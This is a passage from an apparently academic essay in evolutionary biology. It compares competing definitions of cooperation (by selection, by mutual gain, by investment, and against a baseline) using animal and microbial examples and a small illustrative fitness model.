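The stag hunt is a good argument for the outcome view. A stag hunter gains from its partner's help in the hunt, not from its partner getting to eat. West and colleagues' definition therefore excludes the joint hunt, unless the partner's meal later benefits the hunter. A biologist who set aside all such cases as ordinary self-interest would miss a real problem about how animals come to act together.

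### Reasons to define cooperation by its effects

Outcome definitions have a practical advantage because researchers can often measure what a behaviour does without knowing why it evolved. Studies of cooperative breeding, for instance, compare how many offspring breeders raise with and without helpers. It is much harder to find out whether selection favoured helping because of those extra offspring.

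Taborsky especially doubts that anyone could identify a pure by-product in the wild, because a researcher would have to show that a partner's presence and behaviour didn't affect the actor's own costs. Two lions chasing an impala, for example, adjust their movements to each other, and each may spend less energy than it would alone. He would rather measure the total costs and benefits to each animal than separate incidental help from effort directed at a partner. If he is right, any definition that excludes by-products will be hard to apply.

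Definitions based on outcomes are not easy to apply either, since lifetime effects on every party can take years to measure. Bergmüller and colleagues acknowledge that research on exchanges between animals usually doesn't measure fitness. Researchers instead record how each animal responds to the other and infer the animals' strategies. Taborsky avoids this problem by using "cooperation" in its everyday sense of acting together, so that observers can apply the word before they know who gains. The argument from what researchers can observe therefore supports his purely descriptive definition even better than it supports one based on gains.

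Another argument is that incidental benefits are too important in nature to leave out. Requejo-Martínez deliberately includes unintentional benefits, and he refers to the view that biologists need to understand how stable ecosystems emerge from cooperative interactions, whether or not anyone intended them. Many species do depend on what others discard. But West and colleagues don't require intention either, so the two sides don't disagree about that. Ecologists also don't need the word "cooperation" to study an exchange of waste, because they already have "mutualism".

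Requejo-Martínez also shows how hard it is to rely on effects alone. He counts an act as cooperative as long as it doesn't reduce the recipient's fitness, so animals that merely leave each other alone can qualify. Yet he excludes benefits that one party forces from another. His example is ants that look after aphids as long as the aphids feed them, and kill the aphids otherwise. The aphids might still do better than they would without protection, but he rules out the arrangement because of how the ants get the food.

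By-product exchanges can also lead to help that takes more effort or resources. Ants could benefit from tending a fungus only because it already grew in a way that was useful to them. If "cooperation" covers the exchange from the beginning, biologists can follow a single relationship as one partner begins to put more into it. But they would still need separate terms for the stages, because the interesting change happens when one partner's benefit begins to affect what the other does.

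Requejo-Martínez's stronger argument is that definitions based on selection fail when selection acts against the behaviour. When cheats outgrow siderophore-producing bacteria in a well-stirred flask, for example, selection acts against secretion. The remaining producers still supply their neighbours with iron, and Sachs and colleagues could call this cooperation until the last producer dies. West and colleagues can call it cooperation only if they count the selection that favoured secretion in the past.

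### Different causes under one name

The main objection to outcome definitions is that they group together behaviours that have different causes and will respond differently when conditions change. Bergmüller and colleagues' work on cooperative breeding illustrates this. In some species, such as the African cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*, there is evidence that helpers work in exchange for being allowed to stay on the territory. The dominant fish may punish or evict them if they stop helping.

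Two helper fish may drive the same predator away from a nest for different reasons. One helps so that the breeders will let it stay, and the other is protecting itself. The breeders benefit equally from both. If they stopped punishing idle helpers, the first fish would have less reason to defend the nest, but the second would still defend it. A researcher who studied only the first fish and concluded that punishment maintains cooperation would be wrong about the second.

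The best reply is that biologists can identify cooperation by its effects and classify its causes separately. Bergmüller and colleagues do this with four questions. They first ask whether an individual invests in its partner, meaning that it gives something up to benefit the partner. If it does, they ask whether the partner invests in return, whether the return comes from the partner or a third party, and whether rewards or harm maintain the behaviour. By-product mutualism is cooperation without investment. Leimar and Hammerstein (2010), in *Cooperation for direct fitness benefits*, likewise discuss by-product benefits as one of several explanations for cooperation.

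Bshary and Bergmüller argue that different research questions need different terms. For example, when someone pays an unrelated person's restaurant bill, an evolutionary theorist asks how paying could raise the payer's fitness, a game theorist asks how the payer could secure repayment, and a psychologist asks what makes generosity feel good. They doubt that any single terminology will ever satisfy everyone, because a recent article on the subject drew 22 published replies. They recommend that authors define every term they use.

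The reply works only if researchers still ask about causes after they have found a benefit. Some of the microbiologists whom Hesse and O'Brien criticise did not ask. But West and colleagues' category also covers behaviours with different causes. It includes birds that feed a sibling's chicks and fish that help because they would otherwise be evicted, and a change in relatedness or punishment would affect these animals differently. Under either definition, researchers have to look for the particular cause.

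West and colleagues can answer that the behaviours in their category share at least one cause, because the recipient's benefit helps explain why selection favours them. Behaviours that benefit others only as a by-product lack that cause. Bergmüller and colleagues first ask whether the actor has invested anything in its partner, a different test that separates out many of the same cases.

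## Intermediate views: extra investment and departure from a baseline

Connor built a classification of mutual benefit around investment. He sorted benefits by how they pass from one individual to another, which gave him three kinds. Earlier schemes sorted partnerships by what they achieve, such as pollination or protection, but different mechanisms can produce the same result. Grooming, for instance, may be help for relatives in one species and a repaid favour in another.

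One kind of benefit is a by-product, which requires no extra investment from the actor. For example, ants hunt caterpillars on black cherry trees for food, and the trees lose fewer leaves as a result.

An invested benefit comes from a costly act that selection favours because it helps someone else and brings a return that outweighs the cost. Hornbills in Africa feed alongside dwarf mongooses and catch prey that the mongooses disturb. The hornbills warn of birds of prey that hunt mongooses, including those that are no danger to hornbills, but don't react to birds of prey that threaten neither species. Warning of a hawk that hunts mongooses but not hornbills does nothing for the hornbill's own safety, so Connor counts those warnings as investment.

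A purloined benefit is one that the recipient takes, as a parasite or predator does. Connor (2007) later called such benefits "extracted" in *Invested, extracted and byproduct benefits*. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of oropendolas, which then feed the cowbird chicks along with their own. But cowbird chicks also eat botfly larvae off their nestmates. Where oropendolas nest near certain stinging insects, botflies are rare and the cowbirds are just parasites. Elsewhere, removing the larvae helps the oropendolas more than losing the food harms them, so both species gain. Under an all-parties definition that covers different species, taking the food is therefore part of cooperation only where both species gain.

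Each side of a partnership can receive any of the three kinds of benefit, which gives six possible pairings. After reviewing known partnerships between species, Connor suggested that most or all of them began with a by-product benefit to at least one side. He based this on plausible examples and thought it too early to count how common each pairing was.

### Investing in a by-product

Pseudo-reciprocity combines investment with by-products. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, defines it as an unconditional investment that makes a by-product return inevitable. Connor's own definition requires only that the investment make the return more likely.

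One of his examples is the evening bat. Females sometimes nurse unrelated pups, and the biologist Gerald Wilkinson suggested why. A female gives up some milk, which makes the pup more likely to survive. Once grown, the pup hunts for itself and sometimes finds plenty of food. The female that nursed it, or her own young, can follow it there after an unsuccessful hunt. The grown pup does nothing for her sake, and would fly to the same place even if nobody followed.

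The unrelated pups in Wilkinson's account are daughters, the sex that stays in the colony. This fits the explanation, because a pup that left could not later lead its nurse to food. But a daughter that stayed could also nurse her former nurse's young, which would be ordinary reciprocity.

The difference matters because reciprocity creates a temptation to cheat. If two bats take turns nursing each other's pups, each could gain by accepting the help without returning it. Connor argues that neither partner can cheat in pseudo-reciprocity. A female that withheld milk would reduce her own chance of having a successful hunter to follow, and a grown pup that stopped hunting would go hungry.

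This is a good argument about the two partners' basic incentives, but it doesn't rule out every kind of exploitation. Connor notes that a recipient might give false information about how much help it needs. Other bats in the colony could also follow the grown pup without having nursed any pup themselves. The investment is then worthwhile only if enough of the return reaches the female that nursed the pup, or her young.

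Bshary and Bronstein (2004), in *Game Structures in Mutualistic Interactions*, add that the return may depend on how much the partner receives. Some butterfly caterpillars, for example, secrete a sugary liquid that ants drink, and the ants protect them from predators. If a caterpillar secretes too little, the ants may do better by feeding elsewhere. Ants that leave could simply be looking for better food, although an observer might think they were punishing the caterpillar for giving too little, as a tit-for-tat player would.

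Naomi Pierce, who studied these caterpillars, suggested in 1987 that they and the ants might be in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Connor thinks this unlikely because a caterpillar that stopped feeding its ants would be exposed to predators while the ants looked for food, and ants that stopped guarding a caterpillar would lose a source of food. If so, each side does better by continuing, but Connor inferred the likely payoffs and did not measure them.

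### When only one partner cooperates

The hornbills and mongooses contribute to their partnership for different reasons. A hornbill's extra warnings help keep mongooses alive, and those mongooses disturb more prey for the hornbill to catch. The mongooses' benefit is therefore part of the reason for the warnings. But mongooses search for food because they are hungry, and would do so even if no hornbill ever ate what they disturbed.

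Under West and colleagues' definition, the hornbill cooperates with the mongoose by giving these warnings, but the mongoose does not cooperate with the hornbill by foraging. The same is true under a test based on investment. Connor adds that the mongooses would also be investing if they kept foraging for the hornbills' benefit after they had eaten enough. However, he knew of no partnership between species in which both sides invest in by-products in this way.

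It can be hard to tell whether a partner's contribution is a by-product or an investment. Leimar and McNamara say that when ants protect plants and insects in return for food, the protection can be a by-product of the ants' regular foraging. The ants on the black cherry tree fit this description because they eat the caterpillars. But on the bush morning glory, ants repeatedly attack the feet of grasshoppers until the grasshoppers leave. Connor thinks these ants are probably not trying to eat the grasshoppers, so this may be investment in the plant.

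Some biologists put by-products and extra investments in one category. Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin described pseudo-reciprocity as a lopsided form of by-product mutualism in which the partners act one after the other. They included animals that call others to food so that they can feed more safely in company. Connor objects that the caller does something extra to bring the others, so the call is not a by-product of feeding. In his view, only what the others do after they arrive is ordinary selfish behaviour.

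Connor's argument is stronger if the aim is to explain why the animal calls. The animal would get the same food if it fed silently, so the explanation has to include the call's effect on those that hear it. Putting calling and feeding in the same category hides that difference.

### Investment as a test of cooperation

Connor's categories suggest an intermediate definition, on which an actor cooperates only when it provides a benefit at some cost beyond what its own immediate interest requires. Hesse and O'Brien's requirement that cooperative traits be costly suggests a similar definition. Connor himself was classifying benefits and did not propose investment as a definition of cooperation. He describes by-product mutualisms as "forms of cooperation that do not involve investment".

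An animal invests in a partner only when it accepts a loss for the partner's benefit. The ecologist Kathleen Keeler modelled mixed flocks of birds and treated competition for food as part of what each bird invests. Connor rejects this use of "invest" because each bird puts up with the competition for its own safety. By the same reasoning, an animal that wears down its teeth eating fruit isn't investing in the plant whose seeds it drops.

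This test often agrees with West and colleagues' definition, but a behaviour can be selected for its effect on others without any extra investment by the actor. Under their definition, chasing the crow from the shared hedge counts as cooperation if it also keeps neighbours who will help the next year. But the chase fails the investment test if the birds would have chased just as hard to protect their own eggs alone.

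A wasp that lives on the valley oak raises the same problem in nature. The wasp makes the tree grow galls, swellings that its larvae feed on. The galls secrete honeydew, which attracts ants, and the ants drive away insects that would attack the larvae. The biologist Jan Washburn argued that the honeydew is not an investment by the wasp, because the oak supplies it and the wasp gives up nothing to produce it.

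Connor replies that about 35 related species make galls on this oak, but only this wasp's galls secrete honeydew. The wasp therefore probably has an adaptation that causes the secretion, and he thinks this makes the honeydew no more free than prey that a predator has to catch. The comparison with other wasps is good evidence for an adaptation but weak evidence about its cost. If the cost is negligible, feeding the ants could still count as cooperation under West and colleagues' definition, but not under the investment test. This is a reason to treat cost as a clue to why a behaviour evolved rather than as part of the definition.

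The investment test also needs a baseline. To show that a hornbill gives extra warnings, researchers need some idea of how many it would give for its own benefit alone.

### Bull and Rice's baseline

In 1991 the biologists James Bull and William Rice explicitly defined cooperation by comparison with a baseline. In a passage that Requejo-Martínez quotes, they place interactions on a continuum from severe parasitism to mutual benevolence. They argue that a level of cooperation needs an evolutionary explanation only to the extent that it differs from the baseline, or "null" point. They concede that calculating this point is "somewhat subjective", and they say that calling a trait cooperative need only mean that it is more cooperative than "some feasible alternative".

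Whether a behaviour counts as cooperative can depend on whether it is compared with the null point or with a feasible alternative. An elephant produces dung whether or not there are beetles nearby, so its behaviour doesn't depart from the null point. But it could feasibly do something less useful to beetles, such as defecating only in rivers. Compared with that, leaving dung on the ground is cooperative.

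A behaviour almost always has some alternative that would be worse for the recipient. Suppose that one strain of a parasite reduces its host's offspring by two and another reduces them by five. The milder strain is more cooperative, even though the host would be better off with neither. Comparing behaviours with feasible alternatives is therefore a good way to rank them, which may be all that a researcher with two strains needs, but it doesn't establish where on the ranking cooperation begins.

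A null point could supply that threshold, but someone has to choose it. If the baseline for a bird joining a flock is what it would do with no other birds around, which is feed alone, then joining departs from the baseline and helps the neighbours. If the baseline is what the bird would do if its neighbours' safety made no difference to it, then joining is not a departure, because the bird would join anyway.

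Neither baseline is unreasonable, but the second is close to the requirement in West and colleagues' definition, expressed as a comparison. Anyone who chooses it has already accepted most of that definition, so the baseline can't independently support excluding the flock.

Requejo-Martínez's null point, where he can use it, is a passive individual that does nothing to help or harm others but is still affected by what they do. He acknowledges that such an individual may not exist, for example when every member of a population is reproducing and competing. In that case, he suggests using either an arbitrary fixed value or the population average, which can change over time.

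Bshary and Bronstein define cheating as providing less to a partner than the average member of the species would, an idea they credit to Bull and Rice. Individuals that give little because they are in poor condition therefore count as cheats.

Suppose caterpillars give their ants an average of 10 drops of liquid an hour. By that standard, a caterpillar that gives 8 is a cheat. If the average later falls to 6, a caterpillar that gives 8 is more generous than most, although its ants receive the same amount as before. If every caterpillar gives 10, none departs from the average, even if making the liquid uses a lot of their resources.

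An average is therefore useful for finding individuals that contribute less than others, and selection acts on such differences. But the average can't show whether the species as a whole cooperates, because a species can't differ from its own average.

### Partners with no solitary life left

Choosing a baseline is harder when neither partner lives alone any more. Some acacia trees house ants in swollen thorns and feed them with small nutritious growths. The ants throw plant-eating insects off the tree and cut back vines that grow towards it. Connor describes the partnership as obligate, meaning each species depends on the other.

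Removing the ants to see what happens to the tree would not recreate the life of its ancestors, because ant-defended acacias have lost the chemical defences against insects that related species without ant defenders have.

Suppose insects eat 60 per cent of the leaves on an acacia whose ants have been removed, 10 per cent on an acacia with ants, and 10 per cent on a relative that defends itself with chemicals. The ants save half of the leaves if the baseline is the acacia without ants. They save none if the baseline is the relative, although the acacia no longer has to make the chemicals. The first comparison measures how much the tree depends on the ants now, and the second is closer to what it gained by forming the partnership.

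It is just as hard to say what the ants would do without the tree. They don't eat the insects they throw off it, so Connor counts this defence as investment. The partnership may have begun when ants ate insects on the plant, as they still do on the black cherry, but later changes could have hidden its origin. It is less clear whether cutting back vines counts as investment, because it may have begun either as help for the tree or as a way for the ants to keep out rival and predatory ants.

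The behaviour of a related species can sometimes serve as the missing baseline. Yucca moths lay eggs in yucca flowers, where their larvae eat some of the seeds. The female also gathers pollen with specialised structures and places it on the flower. A moth from a related group, *Greya politella*, pollinates its host plant only passively. This suggests that the yucca moth's ancestors were also passive pollinators and that its deliberate-looking behaviour departs from theirs. The comparison is informative only if *Greya* has kept the ancestral habit.

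A trait's structure can also help identify investments. Connor can see no use for the acacia's ant housing and food growths except to support ants, so he is confident that they are investments, even though the tree has no solitary life to use as a baseline.

Vitamins made by bacteria in an animal's gut are harder to classify, and Connor thinks biologists may never know whether they are by-products or investments. He suggests asking whether the bacteria would gain enough from a healthier host to make the investment worthwhile. Investment is unlikely if they would not, but even if they would, the vitamins could still be a by-product that happens to bring a return.

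An all-parties definition applies more easily to such partnerships, because if each partner would die without the other, both gain from being together. But this judgment also depends on a baseline, namely what would happen to the partners if they were separated now.

### Five cases compared

The table compares the four views. In the all-parties column, only direct fitness counts as gain. A behavior qualifies in the investment column only if the actor bears a cost for the recipient's benefit, and in the baseline column only if the actor helps more than it otherwise would.

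| Is it cooperation? | Selected-for | All-parties | Investment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way use of waste | No | No | No | No |
| Mutual use of waste | No | Yes | No | No, at the same growth rate |
| Extra waste released for a return | Yes, by the releaser | Yes, by the pair | Yes, by the releaser | Yes, by the releaser |
| Joining a flock for safety | No | Yes | No | Depends on the baseline |
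| Costly help to a relative | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All four views exclude the elephant whose dung feeds beetles.

The views differ on two bacteria that live on each other's waste because only the all-parties view depends solely on the gains. For the baseline view, a fair comparison is between cells growing at the same rate. Bacteria that feed on a partner's waste grow faster, so they may discharge more waste than they would alone, but this is a consequence of growth and not extra help.

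When one species releases extra waste to get more food back, this counts as cooperation under all four views. Under the all-parties view, the exchange between the two species is cooperative, while under the others only the species that releases the extra waste is cooperating.

The all-parties view counts joining a flock as cooperation because every bird becomes safer. The selected-for and investment views don't, because the joining bird acts only for its own safety and gives up nothing extra for its neighbours. The baseline view counts it only if the baseline is feeding alone.

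Helping a relative reverses the pattern. The helper bears a cost because its relative gains, so the help counts as cooperation under the selected-for, investment and baseline views. It doesn't count under the all-parties view, because the helper loses direct fitness. It would count if indirect fitness were treated as a gain. It could also count if the relatives helped each other at different times, since each might then gain more as a recipient than it lost as a helper. Connor would call such an association mutualistic, but not the individual acts of help within it.

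## What it means to be selected because of a benefit

The selected-for definition depends on the causal claim that selection favours a behaviour partly because a recipient gains from it. A small illustrative model with made-up numbers can turn this claim into a calculation and show cases where the claim is ambiguous.

### A microbe with two reasons to release waste

Suppose a microbe releases *z* units of waste. Getting rid of waste helps the cell, but pumping it out uses energy, so each further unit helps less than the one before. The cell's private payoff, meaning what it gains regardless of what happens to others, is 20*z* − *z*². The first unit adds 19 to its fitness, the tenth adds 1, and an eleventh would reduce it by 1.

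A neighbouring cell feeds on the waste and gains 4*z*. Its gain can influence selection on the release if the two cells are related, with relatedness *r*, or if some of the gain comes back to the actor. Let *k* be the share that returns to the actor but not to its rivals. The return takes nothing from the neighbour, which might simply grow faster and leak more of its own waste. The actor's inclusive fitness, which combines its direct and indirect fitness, is then

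20*z* − *z*² + 4(*r* + *k*)*z*,

which is greatest when *z* = 10 + 2(*r* + *k*).

If *r* and *k* are both zero, the best level of release is 10 units. The neighbour gains 40, but this doesn't affect the result. Ten units would still be best if the neighbour gained a hundred times as much, or if the waste poisoned it.

Now suppose that the neighbour is unrelated but half of its gain returns to the actor, so *r* is 0 and *k* is 0.5.

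| Units released | Private payoff | Return | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 18 | 117 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 11 | 99 | 22 | 121 |
| 12 | 96 | 24 | 120 |

The best level is now 11. The eleventh unit lowers the private payoff by 1 and brings a return of 2, so a mutant that releases it gains 1 overall.

### All eleven units, or only the last

A cell that releases 11 units would have released 10 of them for its own sake, so it is unclear whether all of its release counts as cooperation or only the eleventh unit. West and colleagues describe a species that evolved to release more waste because the extra waste benefits its partner. They call this interaction cooperation but don't say how much of the release counts as cooperation.

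Selection acts on differences between individuals, so the answer depends on which individuals are competing. If some cells release 11 units and the rest release 10, those that release 11 are ahead by 1. Without the return they would be behind by 1, so they succeed because of the neighbour's gain. But if the other cells release nothing, those that release 11 are ahead by 121, and would still be ahead by 99 without the return.

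The "eleventh unit" is the difference between releasing 10 units and releasing 11, not a particular batch of molecules. Selection favours releasing 11 units rather than 10 because of the neighbour's benefit, but it favours releasing 10 rather than none mostly because of the cell's own benefit. Calling the whole release cooperation obscures this difference in reasons. Hesse and O'Brien's definition is better here because it depends on whether selection favours the excess.

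The choice of comparison can also change which of Hamilton's categories a behaviour falls into. Suppose nothing returns to the actor, and its relatedness to the neighbour is one half. The best level is again 11 units. Releasing 11 units rather than none raises the actor's own fitness by 99, so the release is mutually beneficial. Releasing 11 rather than 10 lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 4, which is altruism.

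### When self-interest would have been enough

Now suppose a cell can't vary the amount it releases. It either has a channel that releases 10 units or has no channel and releases nothing. If *k* is 0.5, a cell with the channel gains 100 privately and 20 from the return. The private gain alone would maintain the channel, but the return still adds to its advantage.

Whether selection favours the channel *because of* the neighbour's benefit depends on what "because" means. If the benefit only has to contribute to the advantage, the channel passes the test, since the benefit contributes a sixth of it. If the benefit has to be necessary for selection to favour the channel, the channel fails, since selection would still favour it without the benefit.

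West and colleagues' definition seems to require the contribution test, since the benefit need only be part of the reason a behaviour is selected. But their elephant example is most persuasive under the removal test, because selection would favour defecating even if there were no beetles. The two tests agree about ordinary elephants, which get nothing back from the beetles. If beetles improved the soil enough to give each elephant one extra mouthful of grass a year, defecating would be cooperation under the contribution test but not under the removal test.

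That result counts against relying on the contribution test alone, but even a redundant return affects selection. Suppose every cell starts with a fitness of 1,000. The ratio of cells with the channel to cells without it grows by 12 per cent a generation with the return and by 10 per cent without, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 generations instead of 24. The return can also keep the channel in the population if conditions change. If using the channel lowered the cell's fitness by 10 units before counting the return, a return of 20 would outweigh that loss.

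When the recipient's benefit affects the actor by two routes, and either would be enough to maintain the trait, the removal test should remove the benefit itself, because that is what the definition concerns. Suppose the channel does cost the cell 10, and that *r* and *k* are both 0.5. Kinship contributes 20 and the return contributes another 20. If either disappeared, the other would still maintain the channel, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither is the reason for it. If the waste stopped feeding the neighbour, however, both contributions would vanish and selection would eliminate the channel.

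### Returns that rivals share

The model counts only the return that the actor gets and its rivals don't, because a return shared equally gives the actor no advantage over them. If the microbes live in well-stirred liquid, for example, half of what their neighbours gain still comes back, but it spreads evenly over all the microbes, however much each has released.

If every microbe releases 11 units, each has a private payoff of 99 and receives 22, for a total fitness of 121. A mutant that releases only 10 has a private payoff of 100 and still receives 22, because one cell's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the supply. Its fitness is 122, so its descendants spread until every cell releases 10. Each then has a fitness of 120, lower than when they all released 11.

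The return is large throughout, but it raises every cell's fitness equally, so it doesn't help one type outcompete another. *k* is therefore zero, and for the eleventh unit the cells are in a prisoner's dilemma. If 60 per cent of the neighbour's gain had gone to the cell that released the waste and 10 per cent to each rival, *k* would have been 0.5.

An actor's rivals are the individuals it competes with to leave descendants in the next generation, and they aren't always its companions. West and colleagues show this with a model of competing groups. Suppose each group has four members, and each member starts with one unit of food. A lone cooperator puts its unit into a common store, where the food doubles and is divided equally among all four. The cooperator ends up with half a unit, and its three companions have one and a half each. Groups without a cooperator are a quarter as successful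 as groups with one. An individual's fitness is its share of the group's food multiplied by the group's success.

The cooperator's fitness is then 0.10 and each companion's is 0.30, but a member of a group with no cooperator has a fitness of about 0.06. When cooperators are rare, nearly everyone belongs to a group without one. The cooperator therefore does better than most of the population, though worse than its companions. A benefit shared with companions can still favour the actor if most of its rivals live in other groups.

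### What happens when one reason disappears

Two microbes may release similar amounts of waste for different reasons, and they would evolve differently if those reasons changed. Suppose the waste becomes harmless to the cell that makes it. Releasing it no longer benefits that cell, but pumping it out reduces the cell's fitness as much as before. The term 20*z* disappears from the model. The table gives the best level of release for unrelated cells.

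| | No return | Half the neighbour's gain returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Release helps the cell itself** | 10 | 11 |
| **Release no longer helps the cell itself** | 0 | 1 |

Pure by-product release falls from 10 to 0, while release that also brings a return falls from 11 to 1. These are predictions about evolution, so the change would appear only after strains that release less had arisen and spread.

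In this model the return adds one unit of release in either row because the cost is *z*². If the cost were *z*³, the return would raise the best level from 2.58 to 2.71 while the private gain lasted, and from 0 to 0.82 once the private gain had gone. An experimenter who removed the return while the private gain lasted would see release fall by only about 5 per cent and might conclude that the return hardly mattered. How much of a behaviour a return explains can therefore depend on what else favours the behaviour.

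The model also shows that, with the original costs, a cheat can profit only by withholding the eleventh unit, and only if it receives the return anyway. A cell that cuts its release from 10 units to 9 harms itself, whatever its neighbours do. A cell that cuts from 11 to 10 saves 1. It loses a return of 2 if that return depends on its own release, but otherwise it comes out 1 ahead.

Bergmüller and colleagues make the same point about investment in general. Once an animal invests in a partner, we have to explain why selection doesn't favour withholding that investment. We don't need a similar explanation for the first ten units.

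### Helpers that gain from a larger group

In the microbe's case, private gain explains most of the behaviour. Helping to raise another animal's young is different because feeding them brings the helper no immediate benefit. According to the group augmentation hypothesis, helpers can still gain, even from unrelated young, because they will later live in a larger group.

Kokko, Johnstone and Clutton-Brock (2001), in *The evolution of cooperative breeding through group augmentation*, modelled whether selection could maintain such help. In the model, one dominant animal breeds, and one or two subordinates queue to replace it. A subordinate can help the breeder produce more young, at some risk to its own survival. The more young the breeder produces, the more likely at least one is to join the back of the queue. Kokko and colleagues looked for evolutionarily stable levels of help, at which no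 mutant that helped more or less would do better.

In the model, setting relatedness to zero removes kin selection, and making all the young leave removes group augmentation. With relatedness at zero, helping could still be stable as long as some of the young stayed. Unrelated helpers sometimes gave almost as much help as related ones.

An idle subordinate would survive better and be more likely to inherit the breeder's position. In a group of three, it would also benefit from young that the other subordinate had helped to raise. Helping can still be stable because the harm to the helper's survival rises steeply with the amount of help. In one version of the model, help at level *h* reduces survival by the fraction *h*⁴. Help of 0.5 therefore lowers survival by about 6 per cent, and cutting it to 0.4 recovers less than 4 percentage points, while the animal risks inheriting a smaller group.

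Kokko and colleagues distinguish passive benefits, which are by-products of other animals' mere presence, from active benefits, which come from the help that the young give when they are older. Active benefits depend on what the rest of the population does. If nobody helps, the young won't help later, so an animal that raises them gets no active benefit. Without kinship or passive benefits, both helping and not helping are therefore stable. The microbe model doesn't include this dependence because its *k* is fixed. Kokko and colleagues suggest that kin selection could start the helping and that group augmentation could then become so important that differences in relatedness hardly matter.

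The two causes can also reinforce each other. In one set of calculations, related helpers gave help that reduced their survival by about 10 per cent when all the young left, and by 20 per cent or more when the help strongly increased recruitment. But a larger benefit from group size doesn't always produce more help. If a larger group automatically makes the breeder more productive, helpers may do less, because they need less effort to gain a recruit.

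The return from one kind of help may also depend on other kinds. The 2026 model in *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* assumes that animals survive better in larger groups and that breeders benefit most when helpers divide their effort about evenly between defence and other work, such as feeding. Feeding chicks brings a helper little benefit if a predator then takes them, so in such a group we can't credit feeding alone with a fixed share of the return.

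Both models show what selection could favour, not what it has favoured in any particular species. Kingma, Santema and colleagues (2014), in *Group augmentation and the evolution of cooperation*, list the conditions a real case must meet: help must produce more recruits, and the recruits must stay with the helper for some time and improve its own survival or reproduction. Browning, Patrick and colleagues (2012) reported in *Kin selection, not group augmentation, predicts helping* that kinship explained helping better than group augmentation did in one bird species that depends heavily on helpers.

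Showing that a helper gets nothing back is harder still. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, a study of superb starlings, notes that researchers can propose many by-product returns from helping, including access to mates, resources and future breeding positions. This is another problem for the contribution test, because if any return makes a behaviour cooperation, biologists will rarely be able to show that a behaviour isn't cooperation.

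### Dividing selection into parts

Biologists usually divide selection on social behaviour into direct and indirect parts, but this doesn't separate by-products from behaviour that brings a return. In *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, Lehmann and Keller (2006) count everything that affects the actor's own reproduction as direct. That would include both the microbe's private benefit and its return, and only the term containing *r* would be indirect. They call helping cooperation if the direct part is positive and altruism if it is negative. A microbe that releases 10 units for its own sake would therefore be cooperating, and so would one that releases 11 for a return.

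Lehmann and Keller distinguish two sources of direct benefit. In one, a fraction *f* of the benefit *B* that an act produces goes directly to the actor. Without kinship or repeated meetings, selection favours the act if *fB* is greater than its cost, *C*. If *N* individuals share the benefit equally, *f* is 1/*N*. An act that costs 2 and produces 6 gives the actor a net gain of 1 in a group of two, no net gain in a group of three and a net loss of 0.5 in a group of four. They note that others have called this by-product mutualism.

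*f* and *k* measure different things, though they look alike. *k* measures only what the actor gets back because the recipient gained. The partner's share of the benefit doesn't appear in the condition *fB* > *C*, so selection would favour the act just as strongly if that share went to waste.

The other source of direct benefit, which is closer to *k*, is that the actor's help changes what its partner does later. The benefit must exceed the cost after being multiplied by the chance of meeting again, the reliability of the partner's memory and the strength of its response. Lehmann and Keller model this using partners that return help, but a by-product could also bring the actor a return.

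Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, goes further by giving such feedback its own term in Hamilton's rule. He calls this kith selection, after the old word for friends and neighbours. The term multiplies the partner's effect on the actor's fitness by a measure of how closely the partner's behaviour follows the actor's. His example is a lichen, in which an alga might supply carbon to a fungus that supplies nitrogen in return. The microbe's return would belong in this term, separate from its private payoff. Queller mostly leaves out by-products that bring the actor no feedback, such as the food that vultures get from a lion's kill.

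But kith selection covers more than behaviours selected because they benefit others. Queller includes manipulation, in which an actor changes its partner's behaviour to the actor's advantage. A parasite that made its host gather food for it would receive feedback from the host's behaviour, even though the host gained nothing. To identify cooperation in West and colleagues' sense, a biologist would also have to show that the feedback depended on the partner's gain.

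Even the claim that a recipient has gained depends on how biologists divide up the effects. Krupp (2013), in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, considers a population that can't grow, so any individual's extra offspring must displace another's. A bacterium that releases iron-capturing siderophores and one that releases toxins then both help some individuals and harm others. If biologists add up all the effects, neither act is helpful or harmful overall. Krupp therefore separates the primary effects, on those directly involved, from the secondary effects of changed competition. The neighbour's gain of 4*z* is a primary effect.

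Mathematics alone can't determine which division is right. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, observes that one can always separate a total effect into different component causes. Queller makes the point with a deliberately silly equation that predicts an animal's fitness from its genes and the phase of the moon. The equation correctly predicts whether selection will favour the genes, but nobody would conclude that the moon explains the behaviour. Likewise, a separate term for the recipient's benefit isn't evidence that the benefit matters. Biologists also need some reason to think that selection on the behaviour would be different without that benefit.

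## Past selection, present effects and whether one definition must win

Selection on a behaviour can change, so a recipient's benefit may influence that selection at some times but not others. Biologists can ask why a behaviour first evolved, what maintains it now, and what effects it has now, and the three answers can differ.

West and colleagues define cooperation by the forces that maintain a trait, "and not just those that led to its initial evolution". They contrast this with a common textbook definition of an adaptation, which requires that a trait arose through selection for its current role. Their definition is therefore not strictly one by origin, although some of their wording suggests that it is. In their bacterial example, species A's extra waste "evolved because" it benefited species B. The definition of a signal, which they use as a model, also refers to why the signal evolved.

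They suspect that the difference between how cooperation originates and how it is maintained rarely matters in practice, but they give an example where it does. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers raise the queen's young instead of their own. This is less likely to evolve where queens mate with several males, because the workers are then less closely related to the young they raise. But once such colonies exist, queens can evolve to mate with several males. The conditions under which cooperation first evolves can therefore be stricter than those that maintain it.

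### Three test cases

Suppose a microbe evolves a channel that pumps out a waste product that poisons it. At first nothing else can use the waste. Later an unrelated neighbour evolves to feed on it and leaks food that the microbe eats. Later still, the waste becomes harmless to the microbe, so pumping it out uses energy and brings no benefit except the neighbour's food.

| Stage | Did the channel first evolve to help the neighbour? | Does the neighbour's gain help maintain it? | Does the neighbour gain? |
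|---|---|---|---|
| Waste is poisonous and nothing eats it | No | No | No |
| Waste is poisonous and the neighbour returns food | No | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Waste is harmless and the neighbour returns food | No | Yes, entirely | Yes |

A definition by origin would never count this as cooperation, even at the last stage, when selection would eliminate the channel if the neighbour stopped benefiting. That seems wrong if the definition is meant to identify behaviour that we can't explain without the recipient's gain. West and colleagues' choice handles the case better.

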